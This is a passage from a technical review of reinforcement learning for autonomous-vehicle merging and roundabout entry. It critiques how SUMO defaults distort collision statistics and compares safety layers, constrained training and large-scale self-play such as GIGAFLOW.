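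SUMO adds randomness to represent imperfect driving, but in the default model this randomness only slows cars below their safe speed. The guarantee against crashes also depends on starting from a safe state, and a car that merges too close can violate this condition. Erdmann and Wagner of DLR call crash-free driving a "show-stopper" for modeling traffic safety. Users can make SUMO's drivers misjudge gaps and speeds or sometimes ignore a car with priority, but Erdmann and Wagner say that turning these options into a proper model of traffic safety would still take considerable work.

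### When SUMO overrides the policy

SUMO's safety rules also apply to the ego vehicle unless the researcher turns them off. If the policy commands 15 m/s in the example above, the ego vehicle will drive at about 8.7 m/s. According to SUMO's *Change Vehicle State*, a commanded speed by default can't exceed the car-following model's safe speed, and the car must also stay within its acceleration and braking limits. A policy that has learned to drive into the car ahead could therefore record no collisions.

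At a roundabout, the default has an even larger effect, because the ego vehicle must also obey the right-of-way rules. If the policy tries to enter a gap shorter than SUMO allows, SUMO makes the car wait. The test is supposed to show whether the policy can choose a safe gap, but SUMO has already ruled out the dangerous ones.

A setting called the speed mode controls these checks. Mode 31, the default, leaves all of them on, mode 55 turns off the right-of-way check for approaching cars, and mode 96 turns everything off. Flow's "aggressive" preset is mode 0, which still makes the ego vehicle respect the speed limit and give way to cars already inside a junction. Two studies that both report turning off SUMO's safety checks could therefore have tested their policies under different rules.

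A separate setting controls lane changes. By default, SUMO carries out a requested lane change only if it is safe, and adjusts the speeds of the ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic to make the change possible. This makes merging much easier because other drivers make room as soon as the policy requests a lane change. The merge 5 metres ahead of a faster car could happen only with these checks off.

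Collisions are possible even with every check on. A SUMO developer who signs as Jakob explained on the project's mailing list in 2018 that the limit on braking takes priority over the safe speed. If a car can't slow down fast enough to reach its safe speed, it brakes as hard as it can and may still hit something.

When SUMO's checks are on, a low collision rate reflects both the policy and SUMO's rules. That would be a fair test of a vehicle that used the same rules on the road. Turning the checks off tests the policy without those rules, although other drivers may still prevent collisions by braking.

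### What SUMO counts as a collision

By default, SUMO can record a collision between cars that never touch. According to SUMO's *Safety*, the simulator registers one whenever the gap between two cars in the same lane falls below the following car's minimum gap, normally 2.5 metres. The developers chose this rule to expose faults in the default car-following model, which should never let the gap get that small. In the dense merge studied by Bouton and colleagues, where cars were sometimes less than 2 metres apart, SUMO's defaults would have recorded collisions in ordinary queueing. Setting the minimum-gap factor option to zero limits the count to physical contact.

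The defaults can also miss real crashes, because SUMO checks for collisions between cars crossing or joining inside a junction only if the user turns that check on. It never checks for them on junctions set to "unregulated". Since each entry to a roundabout is a junction, a study that leaves the check off can miss the crash it was set up to detect. Jakob wrote in 2021 that the check looks for overlap between the vehicles' shapes, so a mistake in the road map, such as a misplaced waiting line, can produce false collisions.

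After a collision, SUMO by default removes the rear car and puts it back on the next section of its route, which the documentation calls teleporting. The other car drives on. If the ego vehicle was the rear car, it can still reach its destination, and a program that counts arrivals without checking the collision log would record a success. Users can instead have SUMO remove both cars, leave them where they are, or stop them for a while so that other traffic has to react to the wreck.

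SUMO also teleports cars that get stuck. According to SUMO's documentation, this happens to a car at the front of a queue once its speed has stayed below 0.1 m/s for 300 seconds. SUMO issues a warning that includes the reason, which can be that the car was waiting to yield and never found a gap. In a long enough episode, a policy that refuses to enter the roundabout would therefore get through it anyway. Teleporting also shortens queues of other cars, so the ego vehicle may face lighter traffic than the researcher intended. In a mailing-list thread, *Are the data contains "Teleporting Vehicle" Trust-able?*, the advice is to change the time limit and see whether the results change. The thread also includes a rule of thumb from a simulation of Berlin that teleporting isn't a concern if it affects fewer than 1 in 250 vehicles.

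An invented example shows how much these settings can distort a result. Suppose a policy attempts a roundabout 1,000 times with the speed checks off. It hits a circulating car inside the junction in 20 attempts, stops 2 metres behind the car ahead without touching it in 30, and waits at the entry for more than five minutes in 50. Under the default settings, SUMO reports a collision rate of 3%, because it counts the 30 harmless stops and misses the 20 real collisions. The 50 attempts that got stuck may count as successes. With the junction check on and the minimum-gap factor at zero, SUMO counts only the real collisions, and the rate is 2%. If the researcher also turns off teleporting, the success rate falls by up to five percentage points.

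Shortening SUMO's time step from one second to 0.1 seconds makes every simulated driver react faster, which prevents some rear-end collisions. A collision rate from SUMO is hard to interpret unless the paper reports the step length, the speed and lane-change modes, and the collision options.

### Built-in measures of near misses

SUMO can also record near misses, through a feature called the SSM device (for surrogate safety measures). A researcher attaches it to a vehicle, and it logs encounters with other vehicles within 50 metres. SUMO's *SSM Device* lists the main measures and the default level at which each one flags a conflict:

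- Time-to-collision (TTC), flagged below 3 seconds.
- The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), which is the constant braking the following car would need, flagged above 3 m/s².
- Post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one car leaving a shared piece of road and the next one reaching it, flagged below 2 seconds.

It also records how hard the equipped vehicle brakes.

For one car following another, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed, and DRAC is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. The first merge above has a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 2 m/s, so TTC is 5 seconds and DRAC is 0.2 m/s². Neither value counts as a conflict, even though the IDM driver brakes at 5.5 m/s². In the bad merge, TTC is 0.83 seconds and DRAC is 3.6 m/s², and both values count as a conflict even though the cars never touch.

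TTC and DRAC are therefore a useful check on a low collision count, because they can reveal merges in which only the other driver's fast braking prevented a crash. Braking alone is a poorer guide, since the IDM also brakes hard in the harmless merge. The device records braking only for the vehicle that carries it, so measuring how much the ego vehicle disturbs others requires equipping the other cars too.

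PET suits roundabout entries, where the danger often comes from the side. In the earlier example of a circulating car 40 metres away, the PET is 1.1 seconds, so SUMO would log the entry as a conflict even though neither driver had to brake.

SUMO's documentation lists several gaps that particularly affect merges. SUMO treats the place where two lanes join as a line across the road instead of an area, its DRAC calculation for merging is incomplete, and it ignores sideways conflicts between cars in neighbouring lanes. It may therefore not record a conflict when a car drifts into the one beside it halfway along a merging lane.

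### Choosing a simulator

Besides SUMO, researchers who study roundabouts and merges use highway-env, CARLA and MetaDrive, an open-source simulator that builds road maps from blocks such as ramps and roundabouts. The four simulators differ mainly in how much of the car and its surroundings they simulate.

| Simulator | What it simulates | What it leaves out | Speed | Usual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
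| SUMO | Every vehicle in a road network, up to the size of a city, with pedestrians and traffic lights | Detailed steering and tyre physics, camera and radar data | Very fast: 9,000 vehicles over 5,000 steps in 8 seconds, without TraCI | Traffic flow and mixed traffic |
| highway-env | One short stretch of road, such as a merge or roundabout, with a few simple cars | Tyre physics, realistic sensor data, city-wide traffic | Light enough for training on a laptop | Quick comparisons of learning algorithms |
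| MetaDrive | Cars with basic physics on a large number of generated maps | Photorealistic scenery, much of the variety of human driving | Fast enough for training on an ordinary PC | Testing whether a policy copes with new road layouts |
| CARLA | Detailed 3D towns and highways, with weather, vehicle physics, cameras and lidar | City-scale traffic, much of the variety of human driving | Usually the slowest of the four, because it draws 3D scenes | Policies that drive from sensor data |

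SUMO's speed advantage shrinks when a policy needs a lot of information. The figure in the table comes from a test based on traffic in Bologna. In that test, reading every vehicle's position at every step from a Python program raised the running time from 8 seconds to 90. Having SUMO send the positions automatically cut this to 42 seconds. A merge policy that reads only a few nearby cars would slow the simulation much less. Researchers can also build SUMO into their own program, which avoids the delay of sending messages between the two.

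By default, a car in SUMO changes lane within a single time step, so at a merge it appears in front of another car with no warning. On a real road, the other driver would see it start to move across. CARLA simulates suspension and tyre friction, so it can show whether a car can physically make the manoeuvre the policy selects.

A test run in a detailed simulator doesn't necessarily use that detail. Yan and colleagues ran their merges in CARLA without using its cameras. That is a reasonable simplification for a study of gap choice, and a simpler simulator might have served nearly as well. The cameras would be needed to study whether a car can spot a motorcycle in the rain.

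### A typical early study, and current practice

The highway-env roundabout study by Yuan and colleagues is typical of early work in this field. It compared three learning algorithms on a laptop, each with the same reward and a similar small neural network. The first was PPO, and the second was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older method that also limits how far each update can change the policy. The third, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains one network to choose precise throttle and steering settings and another to estimate how much reward that choice will bring. The other cars behaved simply and could avoid collisions in light traffic.

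From the 50 test runs of each policy, Yuan and colleagues calculated a safety score that they called the collision rate:

1 − 1,000 × (number of collisions ÷ number of time steps)

Despite the name, a higher score is safer. TRPO scored 0.73, PPO 0.68 and DDPG 0.43. Yuan and colleagues combined this score with others for lane-keeping, efficiency, comfort and energy use, with collisions making up about 48% of the total. TRPO had the highest combined score at 0.83, followed by PPO at 0.78 and DDPG at 0.66, although PPO gave the most comfortable ride.

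The evidence that TRPO was safer than PPO is weak. The paper doesn't give the number of collisions, only that each set of 50 runs took more than 5,000 time steps. PPO's score is consistent with two collisions in about 6,250 steps, and TRPO's with two in about 7,400. The two policies may have crashed equally often, with TRPO scoring higher only because its runs took longer. Even if the counts differed, the difference could easily be luck. Two crashes in 50 runs is a rate of 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%.

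Dividing collisions by time steps also rewards slow driving, because a policy that crashes just as often per trip but takes twice as long gets a better safety score. Measuring collisions per attempt would avoid this problem. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2025) have since released the code (*Code underlying the publication*), so other researchers could rerun the tests and report the counts.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the TRPO policy on a highway and a merge without further training. Ten experts rated its driving on a scale of 1 to 3. It received full marks for lane-keeping in both places. Its lowest scores, 1.0 on the highway and 1.5 at the merge, were for changing lanes, which is most of what a merge requires. The researchers attributed these scores to the small amount of lane-changing in the policy's roundabout training.

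Many of the same choices remain common in newer work. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 peer-reviewed papers that used CARLA. More than 80% relied on model-free methods, which learn from trial and error without building a model of how the traffic will respond. All three algorithms that Yuan and colleagues compared are also model-free. The most common measures in the reviewed papers were success rate, collision rate, deviation from the lane and an overall driving score.

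Delavari and colleagues list safety guarantees, a lack of variety in simulated behavior, and the move from simulation to physical cars among the open problems. They leave out studies in which several cars learn together, so their review covers little of the kind of training that Hu and colleagues used for merging.

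## The case for safety limits outside the learned policy

Most of the policies described so far learned to avoid crashes because a crash lowered their score. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that a penalty alone, however large, can't make accidents rare enough for a car on a public road. The paper concludes that safety limits belong outside the part of the system that learns.

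### Why a larger penalty is not enough

Suppose an episode ends in an accident with probability p and then earns a reward of −r, while every other episode earns between −1 and 1. Accidents lower the expected reward by pr. If pr is tiny, a policy can earn more reward overall by merging more boldly, as in the earlier tight-gap example. So r must be much larger than 1/p to keep the accident rate down to p.

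A penalty that large makes the rewards extremely erratic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the variance of the return R (the total reward for an episode) is then approximately

Var[R] ≈ pr².

Suppose the target is one accident in a million merges, so p = 10⁻⁶, and the accident penalty r is 10⁷. Accidents then lower the average return per episode by 10 points, which outweighs the 2-point gap between the best and worst ordinary episodes. The variance is 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁴ = 10⁸, and the standard deviation is 10⁴, even though nearly every return lies between −1 and 1.

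A policy-gradient method has to estimate from a batch of such episodes which changes to the policy would raise the average return. A batch of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no accident, and a batch without one gives no direct information about what causes accidents. If the batch contains one, the average return drops by 1,000 points, and the update depends almost entirely on what the policy happened to do in that episode. Changing r doesn't help, because for any r the standard deviation of the loss from accidents is about 1/√p times its average, or 1,000 times here.

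The usual way to reduce this kind of noise is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the normal return, from each result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would have to be estimated from the same erratic returns. Their example target is an accident probability of p = 10⁻⁹ per episode, or one accident per billion episodes.

The argument is strongest against learning from crashes alone. A reward can penalise near misses too, as the time-to-collision term used by Yuan and colleagues does, which gives the policy feedback about danger in episodes without a crash. The policy's safety then depends on how well the near-miss measure tracks the real risk. The problem also arises late in training, when crashes are rare. A policy that crashes in one attempt in a hundred has plenty of crashes to learn from, so a penalty may well be enough to reduce the rate to one in a thousand, but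 getting from there to one in a million is much harder.

### Learned desires and an unlearned planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose splitting the driving policy into a learned part that chooses what they call desires and an unlearned planner that turns the desires into a path. They try this on the double merge, where some vehicles from each of two roads must cross to the other side before their shared stretch of road ends.

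The desires are a target speed, a position across the road, and a label of "give way", "take way" (go first) or "keep an offset" for every other vehicle. The position can be on the line between two lanes, which lets the car push for a gap without committing to the next lane.

The planner then compares possible paths for the next second, in ten steps of 0.1 seconds, and gives each a penalty. If the label is "give way", the penalty is zero when the ego vehicle reaches the point where the two paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle. Otherwise, the penalty is the shortfall. For example, if the other vehicle gets there after 0.3 seconds and the ego vehicle after 0.5, the shortfall is 0.3 seconds. The "take way" label reverses the order. The planner adds these penalties to others for missing the desired speed and position, and picks the path with the lowest total that also satisfies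 its hard constraints. The path must stay on the road, and it can't come close to where the planner predicts another vehicle will be at about the same time.

A policy that labels a lorry "take way" at a bad moment can make the car drive awkwardly, but the planner will reject any path that it predicts will hit the lorry. The reward no longer needs a crash penalty to rule out such paths, so it can be designed mainly for comfort and completing the merge.

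Noise in training also grows with the number of decisions in an episode. A double merge takes about 25 seconds, or 250 decisions at ten a second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore arrange the desires as a series of smaller choices, such as whether to change lane and whether to accelerate, and train some of these on stretches of two or three seconds. The policy first imitated human drivers. It then trained in a simulator with the cars split into two groups, which took turns learning for ten rounds.

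The results are videos, with no collision rates. The simulator, the planner and some of the data were proprietary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the work a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. It shows how such a system could work but gives almost no evidence of how safe it is. The one-second horizon may also be too short for the hard constraints to guarantee safety. At 16 m/s, the speed in their example, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs two seconds to stop. A planner that checked only the next second could approve a path after which a crash was unavoidable, so a guarantee also has to ensure that a safe path will still exist later.

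### How safety layers treat an unsafe merge

Other researchers have built safety layers in several ways. To compare them, suppose the ego vehicle is on a ramp at 10 m/s and the policy commands a move into the main lane, where a car 6 metres behind is doing 15 m/s. If the ego vehicle moves over at once and neither car changes speed, they collide after 1.2 seconds.

Action masking removes options before the policy chooses. The policy's network scores each action, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. A mask replaces the score of every forbidden action with a huge negative number, so the policy almost never selects it. Whether this stops the merge depends on which actions the mask forbids. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) masks only impossible actions, such as moving into a lane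 that doesn't exist or accelerating beyond the maximum speed. This mask would allow the merge because the main lane exists.

Chen and colleagues add a second layer that uses predictions to replace unsafe commands, an approach often called shielding. The software simulates the merge and the likely motion of nearby cars for a set number of steps. If two vehicles come too close in the simulation, it rejects the command, simulates the other available actions, and chooses the one that keeps the largest safety margin. Here that would probably be slowing down.

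Whether the software approves the merge depends on how far ahead it predicts. Chen and colleagues' cars make five decisions a second. A three-step prediction covers 0.6 seconds, after which the two cars in the example are still 3 metres apart, so the software could approve the merge. An eight-step prediction covers 1.6 seconds and includes the crash. But if the software models the driver behind with the IDM, it will predict hard braking as soon as the ego vehicle pulls in, and it may approve the merge even with eight steps.

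A policy that can choose only from a catalogue of safe manoeuvres cannot give an unsafe command. In Kamran, Ren and Lauer (2021), *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning*, the planner decides whether the ego vehicle may go first. It assumes the worst case, in which the nearest car behind the conflict zone accelerates at 4 m/s² up to 15 m/s and the nearest car beyond the zone brakes to a stop. The ego vehicle may enter only if it can clear the zone half a second before the car behind could arrive and can still stop behind the car ahead.

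In the example, suppose the zone starts 15 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and is 10 metres long. The other car is about 25 metres from it, allowing for the ego vehicle's length, and could arrive in 1.7 seconds. The ego vehicle needs 2.5 seconds to clear the zone at its present speed, so the planner prepares to stop before it. The policy only chooses how to give way: keep moving in case a gap opens, slow down early, or hold a steady speed until the situation is clearer.

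A control barrier function acts on acceleration and steering. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive when the traffic situation x is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles*, draw an ellipse around each vehicle and define h as the distance between the ellipses minus a required minimum. At each step k, the controls must satisfy

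h(xₖ₊₁) − (1 − γ)h(xₖ) ≥ 0, where 0 < γ ≤ 1.

If γ is 0.1, h can shrink by at most 10% per step. Starting from 5 metres, it must be at least 4.5 metres after one step and 4.05 after two, so it never falls below zero. Suppose the merge command would cut h from 5 metres to 4 in one step. The filter searches for the acceleration and steering closest to the command that keep h at 4.5 or more, and the car turns in more gently or stays on the ramp. This works only if such controls exist at every step, and there may be none when another car is closing very fast.

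Model predictive control treats the merge command as a goal. It plans a series of accelerations and steering angles, applies only the first, and then plans again. If its constraints include a minimum distance from other cars, it can respond to the unsafe command by slowing down and joining behind the faster car. Without that constraint, it may carry out the dangerous merge smoothly. Li, Zhang and colleagues use a predictive controller that limits acceleration and steering but not distance, so they rely on the barrier function to avoid collisions.

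### Limiting the average cost instead

Constrained reinforcement learning sounds similar but changes the training objective instead of checking individual commands. The designer defines a cost c for dangerous events, separate from the reward, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward subject to

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ η.

Here γ is the discount factor from the reward formula, not the barrier function's γ, and η is the limit on expected cost. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that rises during training whenever the policy exceeds the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty.

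The limit still applies only to an average. If each collision has a cost of 1, costs are not discounted and η is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one merge out of a hundred meets the constraint, and nothing prevents any individual crash. The variance argument applies here too, because training has to estimate an average cost that depends on very rare events.

Li, Yuan and colleagues set the limit by combining the passenger's risk setting, from conservative to aggressive, with traffic density. For example, a risk setting of 45% at a density of 0.57 gives a limit of 0.0595. This is not a crash probability, because the limit applies to a cost that includes risky positions and unnecessary manoeuvres as well as collisions. Even so, a passenger who picks a more aggressive setting also accepts more risk on behalf of the driver behind, who has no say in the choice.

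### Early results from merges

Chen and colleagues tested their safety layer in a modified version of highway-env, where several automated cars learned together. The hardest traffic had four to six automated cars and three to five simulated human drivers, with a merging lane 100 metres long. Six cars with five actions each have 15,625 possible combinations, too many to check at every step. The layer therefore checks one car at a time, giving priority to those on the ramp, near its end or close to the car ahead. It checks each later car against the plans it has already approved.

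The table gives their results in the hardest traffic, from 30 test episodes on each of three random seeds, apparently 90 runs per row.

| Steps predicted | Collision rate | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 0.16 | 21.7 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 0 | 22.6 |
| 8 | 0 | 22.7 |
| 9 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 22.5 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 21.3 |
| 14 | 0.05 | 21.8 |

The layer hardly helped when it predicted only three steps ahead, as the example above would suggest. More surprisingly, collisions rose when it predicted more than nine steps ahead, which Chen and colleagues attribute to small random variations in the simulated drivers that add up over a longer prediction. But the differences are only a few crashes, and zero collisions in 90 runs is still consistent with a true collision rate of about 3%.

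The layer's prediction task was also unusually easy, because it predicted human drivers with the same two models that moved the simulated cars, the IDM and a standard lane-changing model called MOBIL, apart from a 5% random variation. The results show that the layer can prevent crashes when it knows almost exactly how other drivers behave, but not how well it works when its predictions are less accurate.

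Chen and colleagues also compared their system with model predictive control, which had a collision rate of 0.40 in the hardest traffic. That controller included collision avoidance only as a term in its cost function, with hard constraints on just acceleration and steering. It could therefore trade a higher risk of collision for lower costs on other terms, a trade-off Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to rule out.

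One of the paper's tables is at most weak evidence against the variance argument. In medium traffic, a collision penalty of 10 gave a collision rate of 0.1, while penalties from 100 to 10,000 all gave zero. The average speed fell only from 24.8 m/s at the smallest penalty to 23.6 at the largest. Large penalties evidently didn't ruin the training. But the speed and collision rate for a penalty of 200 are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for the eight-step safety layer, so the layer was probably on throughout. The tests were also far too small to detect the very low accident rates that the variance argument is about.

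Liu, Dang and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar layer for a single learning car among up to 15 simulated human drivers. They trained it with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. With predictions of seven or nine steps, the car had no collisions in 30 test episodes at any of three traffic levels. Without the layer, its collision rates were 0.17 in easy traffic, zero in medium and 0.1 in hard. (The paper's text gives the 0.17 for hard traffic, but its tables put it under easy.)

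In 30 episodes, those rates correspond to five crashes, none and three. Easy traffic is unlikely to be the most dangerous, so chance probably explains much of the pattern. A PPO policy with no safety layer also avoided collisions in hard traffic, but it averaged 11 m/s, while the car with the layer averaged 25 m/s. This difference in speed is better evidence for the layer than the absence of crashes. The layer let the car keep up with traffic, whereas the PPO policy seems to have avoided crashes partly by driving slowly.

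### Newer designs

The merging study by Li, Yuan and colleagues is more informative because it ran 400 test episodes at each of three traffic densities and separated the effect of constrained training from that of the shield. It also used highway-env, with a 70-metre merging zone. The shield uses predictive control to forecast where each command would take the ego vehicle, and usually replaces a dangerous command with one to slow down.

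The basic policy, with neither constraint nor shield, crashed about nine times in 1,200 episodes. Constrained training alone reduced this to about five. Adding the shield raised it to about eight, and the full system, which also learned from several steps of reward at a time, had about five. These differences mean little with so few crashes, but there is no sign that the shield prevented collisions. Leaving out learning doesn't make a system safe either, since a conventional planner that searches through sample paths crashed about 20 times.

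In dense traffic, the shield clearly reduced the average cost, from 0.23 with constrained training alone to 0.02. Part of this reduction is built in, because the cost includes unexpected manoeuvres, such as turning right after the merge is complete, and the shield blocks these by rule. The success rate also rose, from 97.2% to 99.0% with the full system, but it too depends on cost, since an episode counted as a success only if its total cost stayed below 0.5.

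Li, Yuan and colleagues prove that the shield improves safety, assuming that each replacement command has a lower cost than the original, both immediately and over the rest of the episode. This assumption can fail on a ramp, because slowing down to avoid one car may leave the ego vehicle at the end of the ramp with too little speed to merge.

The roundabout paper by Li, Zhang and colleagues, from October 2026, combines more of these components. A PPO policy sets a speed and a curvature, and a generator turns these into a short reference path for a predictive controller to follow. The controller penalises departures from the path according to a bound that narrows over the episode, a technique called prescribed performance. The barrier function then corrects the controls if necessary. Tests in MetaDrive compared the full system with three baselines and two partial versions.

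| Version | Barrier function? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: PPO alone | No | 67.5% |
| Baseline: PPO and predictive control | No | 63.75% |
| Baseline: PPO guided by a barrier function | Yes | 77.5% |
| Partial: path generator, no narrowing bound | Yes | 38.75% |
| Partial: narrowing bound, no path generator | Yes | 90% |
| Full system | Yes | 96.25% |

The full system did much better than any of the baselines, but the barrier function can't be the main reason, because the four versions that had one ranged in success rate from 38.75% to 96.25%. Most of the improvement came with the narrowing bound, which makes the car follow the policy's intended path more closely. A safety filter seems to do little for the success rate if the other components work against each other.

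These rates come from a monitor that ran during training, not from separate tests of the finished policies. They are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that each is an average over 80 episodes. Li, Zhang and colleagues don't report collision rates, which is a serious omission in a paper about safety. The 3.75% of attempts that failed could have been crashes, cars that left the road or cars that ran out of time.

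### What a guarantee assumes

The guarantee in any of these designs holds only if its assumptions about other drivers, the sensors and the car itself are correct. Worst-case planning assumes the least about drivers because it doesn't need to predict what they will do, but it still has to assume some limit on their behaviour. Kamran and colleagues assume that nobody exceeds 15 m/s, so a car 40 metres from the conflict zone needs at least 2.7 seconds to reach it. A driver speeding at 20 m/s gets there in 2 seconds, and the difference is larger than the half-second margin.

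Their planner also takes the distances and speeds of surrounding cars as given, so it can't protect against a car the sensors miss. The vehicle model can also be wrong. Li, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs ignores friction and inertia and isn't suitable for precise control in highly dynamic road conditions.

Defenders of safety layers can answer that these assumptions are at least written down. Engineers can measure how fast people drive past a particular ramp, test the brakes on a wet road and widen the margins to match. A policy trained on penalties also depends on assumptions about other drivers, but they are implicit in the training traffic and nobody can list them. That is a good reason to add a layer, but it doesn't justify the claim by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that their design can "always ensure functional safety", because the guarantee holds only when the assumptions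 are true.

### Cars that never get in

A safety layer strict enough to rule out every collision may also prevent the ego vehicle from entering. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 5 m/s and must cover 20 metres to clear the conflict zone. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², this takes 2.6 seconds, and Kamran and colleagues' margin brings the total to 3.1. A car approaching at a steady 10 m/s covers 31 metres in that time. Under the worst-case assumption, the approaching car speeds up and covers 44, so the ego vehicle has to wait until the nearest car is at least 44 metres from the zone.

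The rule requires a large gap even when the other driver slows down to let the ego vehicle in. At 5 m/s, the other car must still be 34 metres away, because its driver could speed up again. Even a stopped car must be almost 20 metres away. In the nearly bumper-to-bumper traffic studied by Bouton and colleagues, a rule like this could leave the ego vehicle on the ramp indefinitely.

Defenders of the limits reply that the policy can learn to negotiate within them. In Kamran and colleagues' system, the car can keep moving towards the zone while it still has room to stop, which gives a cooperative driver time to open a gap. They report that the policy learned to recognise cooperative drivers from their recent motion, and that this made its driving faster and more comfortable without causing any collisions.

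*A Conflicts-free, Speed-lossless KAN-based Reinforcement Learning Decision System for Interactive Driving* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem at a roundabout. Its "action inspector" works down a ranked list of actions until it finds a safe one. If there is none, the car follows the nearest vehicle using the IDM until a safe action appears. A penalty applies if the car stays below its expected speed for more than three seconds, which discourages the policy from relying on the inspector. The studies by Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, where speeds were higher with safety layers, also show that a layer doesn't have to slow traffic down.

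These replies work when the traffic has usable gaps or drivers willing to make large ones. But if the traffic never satisfies the check, penalizing the policy for waiting can't help it pass. In very dense traffic, the designer has to assume that a driver who has slowed down to make room won't suddenly accelerate, and accept the risk that one occasionally will.

### Dependence on the layer

A policy that trains behind a safety layer may never learn to drive safely without it. When the layer in Chen and colleagues' system replaces a command, the software stores the replacement and its reward in the training data. The policy learns that slowing down worked, but the data doesn't include the crash that the original command would have caused. The policy may keep proposing the same dangerous merge, and this won't show up in the whole system's collision rate.

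Li, Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by training the policy towards the corrected motion whenever the barrier function changes the planned motion by more than a set amount. But they don't test the trained policy without the filter, so it isn't clear how much the policy learned from the corrections. The comparisons by Chen, Liu and their colleagues don't settle the question either, because their cars without a safety layer had also trained without one.

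The safety layer is meant to stay on whenever the car drives. If it does, what matters is the safety of the whole system, and a policy that needs correcting is no worse than a driver who sometimes needs automatic emergency braking. Large-scale self-play without a safety layer keeps the policy from depending on one, but it also gives up the layer's protection.

The reply is sound only as long as the layer works, and a worse policy relies on the layer more often. Suppose the layer misses one dangerous command in a thousand. If the policy issues such a command in one merge out of ten, the car crashes once in 10,000 merges. If the policy does so in one merge out of a thousand, the crash rate falls to one in a million, which a penalty alone could hardly reach. The real difference could be smaller, since the traffic that confuses the policy may also confuse the layer. Researchers could find out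 by counting how often the layer steps in and testing the policy in simulation with the layer switched off.

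## The case for learning safety from varied simulated traffic

Some researchers would rather improve the traffic a policy learns in than add a layer to catch its mistakes. They think policies fail mainly because their training traffic is limited and uniform. Köprülü and Yıldız's level-1 policy, for example, crashed far more often in mixed traffic than among the kind of cars it had trained with. A policy that practised for far longer, against varied drivers who kept improving, would have to learn to negotiate with almost anyone, and nobody would need to program a merging manoeuvre by hand.

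### How GIGAFLOW trains a policy

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tested this view at a far larger scale than earlier work in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, built at Apple, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. It simulates positions and speeds but no camera images, and it runs 360,000 times faster than real time. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs less than $8,000, or under $5 per million km.

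The researchers stretch, skew and flip eight synthetic road maps to make 128 versions. Each road user starts at a random place and has to reach random destinations. Merges and roundabout entries are unscripted and occur only when routes happen to cross.

GIGAFLOW trains its driving policy with PPO through self-play, so the same neural network controls every car, lorry, bicycle and pedestrian, and the traffic improves as the policy does. Each agent gets a different reward so that they don't all behave the same way.

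The reward has nine parts, most of them with random weights. A collision, for instance, subtracts α + 0.1v points, where v is the speed in m/s and α is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, the most reckless driver loses 1 point for a collision and the most careful driver loses 4. Reaching a waypoint adds 1 point. Other weights cover red lights, harsh acceleration and keeping to the lane. Some of the resulting drivers are cautious, some tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The policy receives the weights of the vehicle it is driving but not the weights or destinations of other vehicles, so other drivers' intentions stay hidden.

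GIGAFLOW also makes some drivers erratic. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. The researchers exclude these drivers' experience from the training data, so the policy doesn't learn to drive like them, but it still has to cope with them.

Training on this scale partly answers the variance argument by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who said that crashes become too rare to learn from. Even if a policy crashed only once every 3 million km, 1.6 billion km of training would contain about 530 crashes. GIGAFLOW also discards the roughly 80% of training samples in which events went almost exactly as the policy's value estimates predicted, so the policy learns from the samples where those estimates were less accurate. But a full run amounts to about 830 million six-minute episodes, so at the variance argument's example target of one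 accident per billion episodes, it would probably contain one accident or none.

The policy needed a lot of training to learn to merge. In one diagnostic test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one, and a copy of the policy drove each car. After 100 million training steps (each a single decision by one driver), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they mostly avoided each other, but only those on the right got through. Cars in the far left lane merged reliably only after 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km of driving.

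### Results and remaining failures

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested a single trained policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. Two of the benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, start from recorded traffic.

| Benchmark | Other cars | Previous best score | GIGAFLOW policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Rule-based cars, with staged hazards | 88.3 | 94.7 |
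| nuPlan | IDM cars that follow lane centres | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | IDM cars that follow recorded human paths | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The scores are out of 100. Waymax has no overall score, so the researchers devised one. In both nuPlan and Waymax, the IDM, with its instant braking, sets the other cars' speeds, so the researchers' description of the recorded scenes as tests among human drivers is only partly true.

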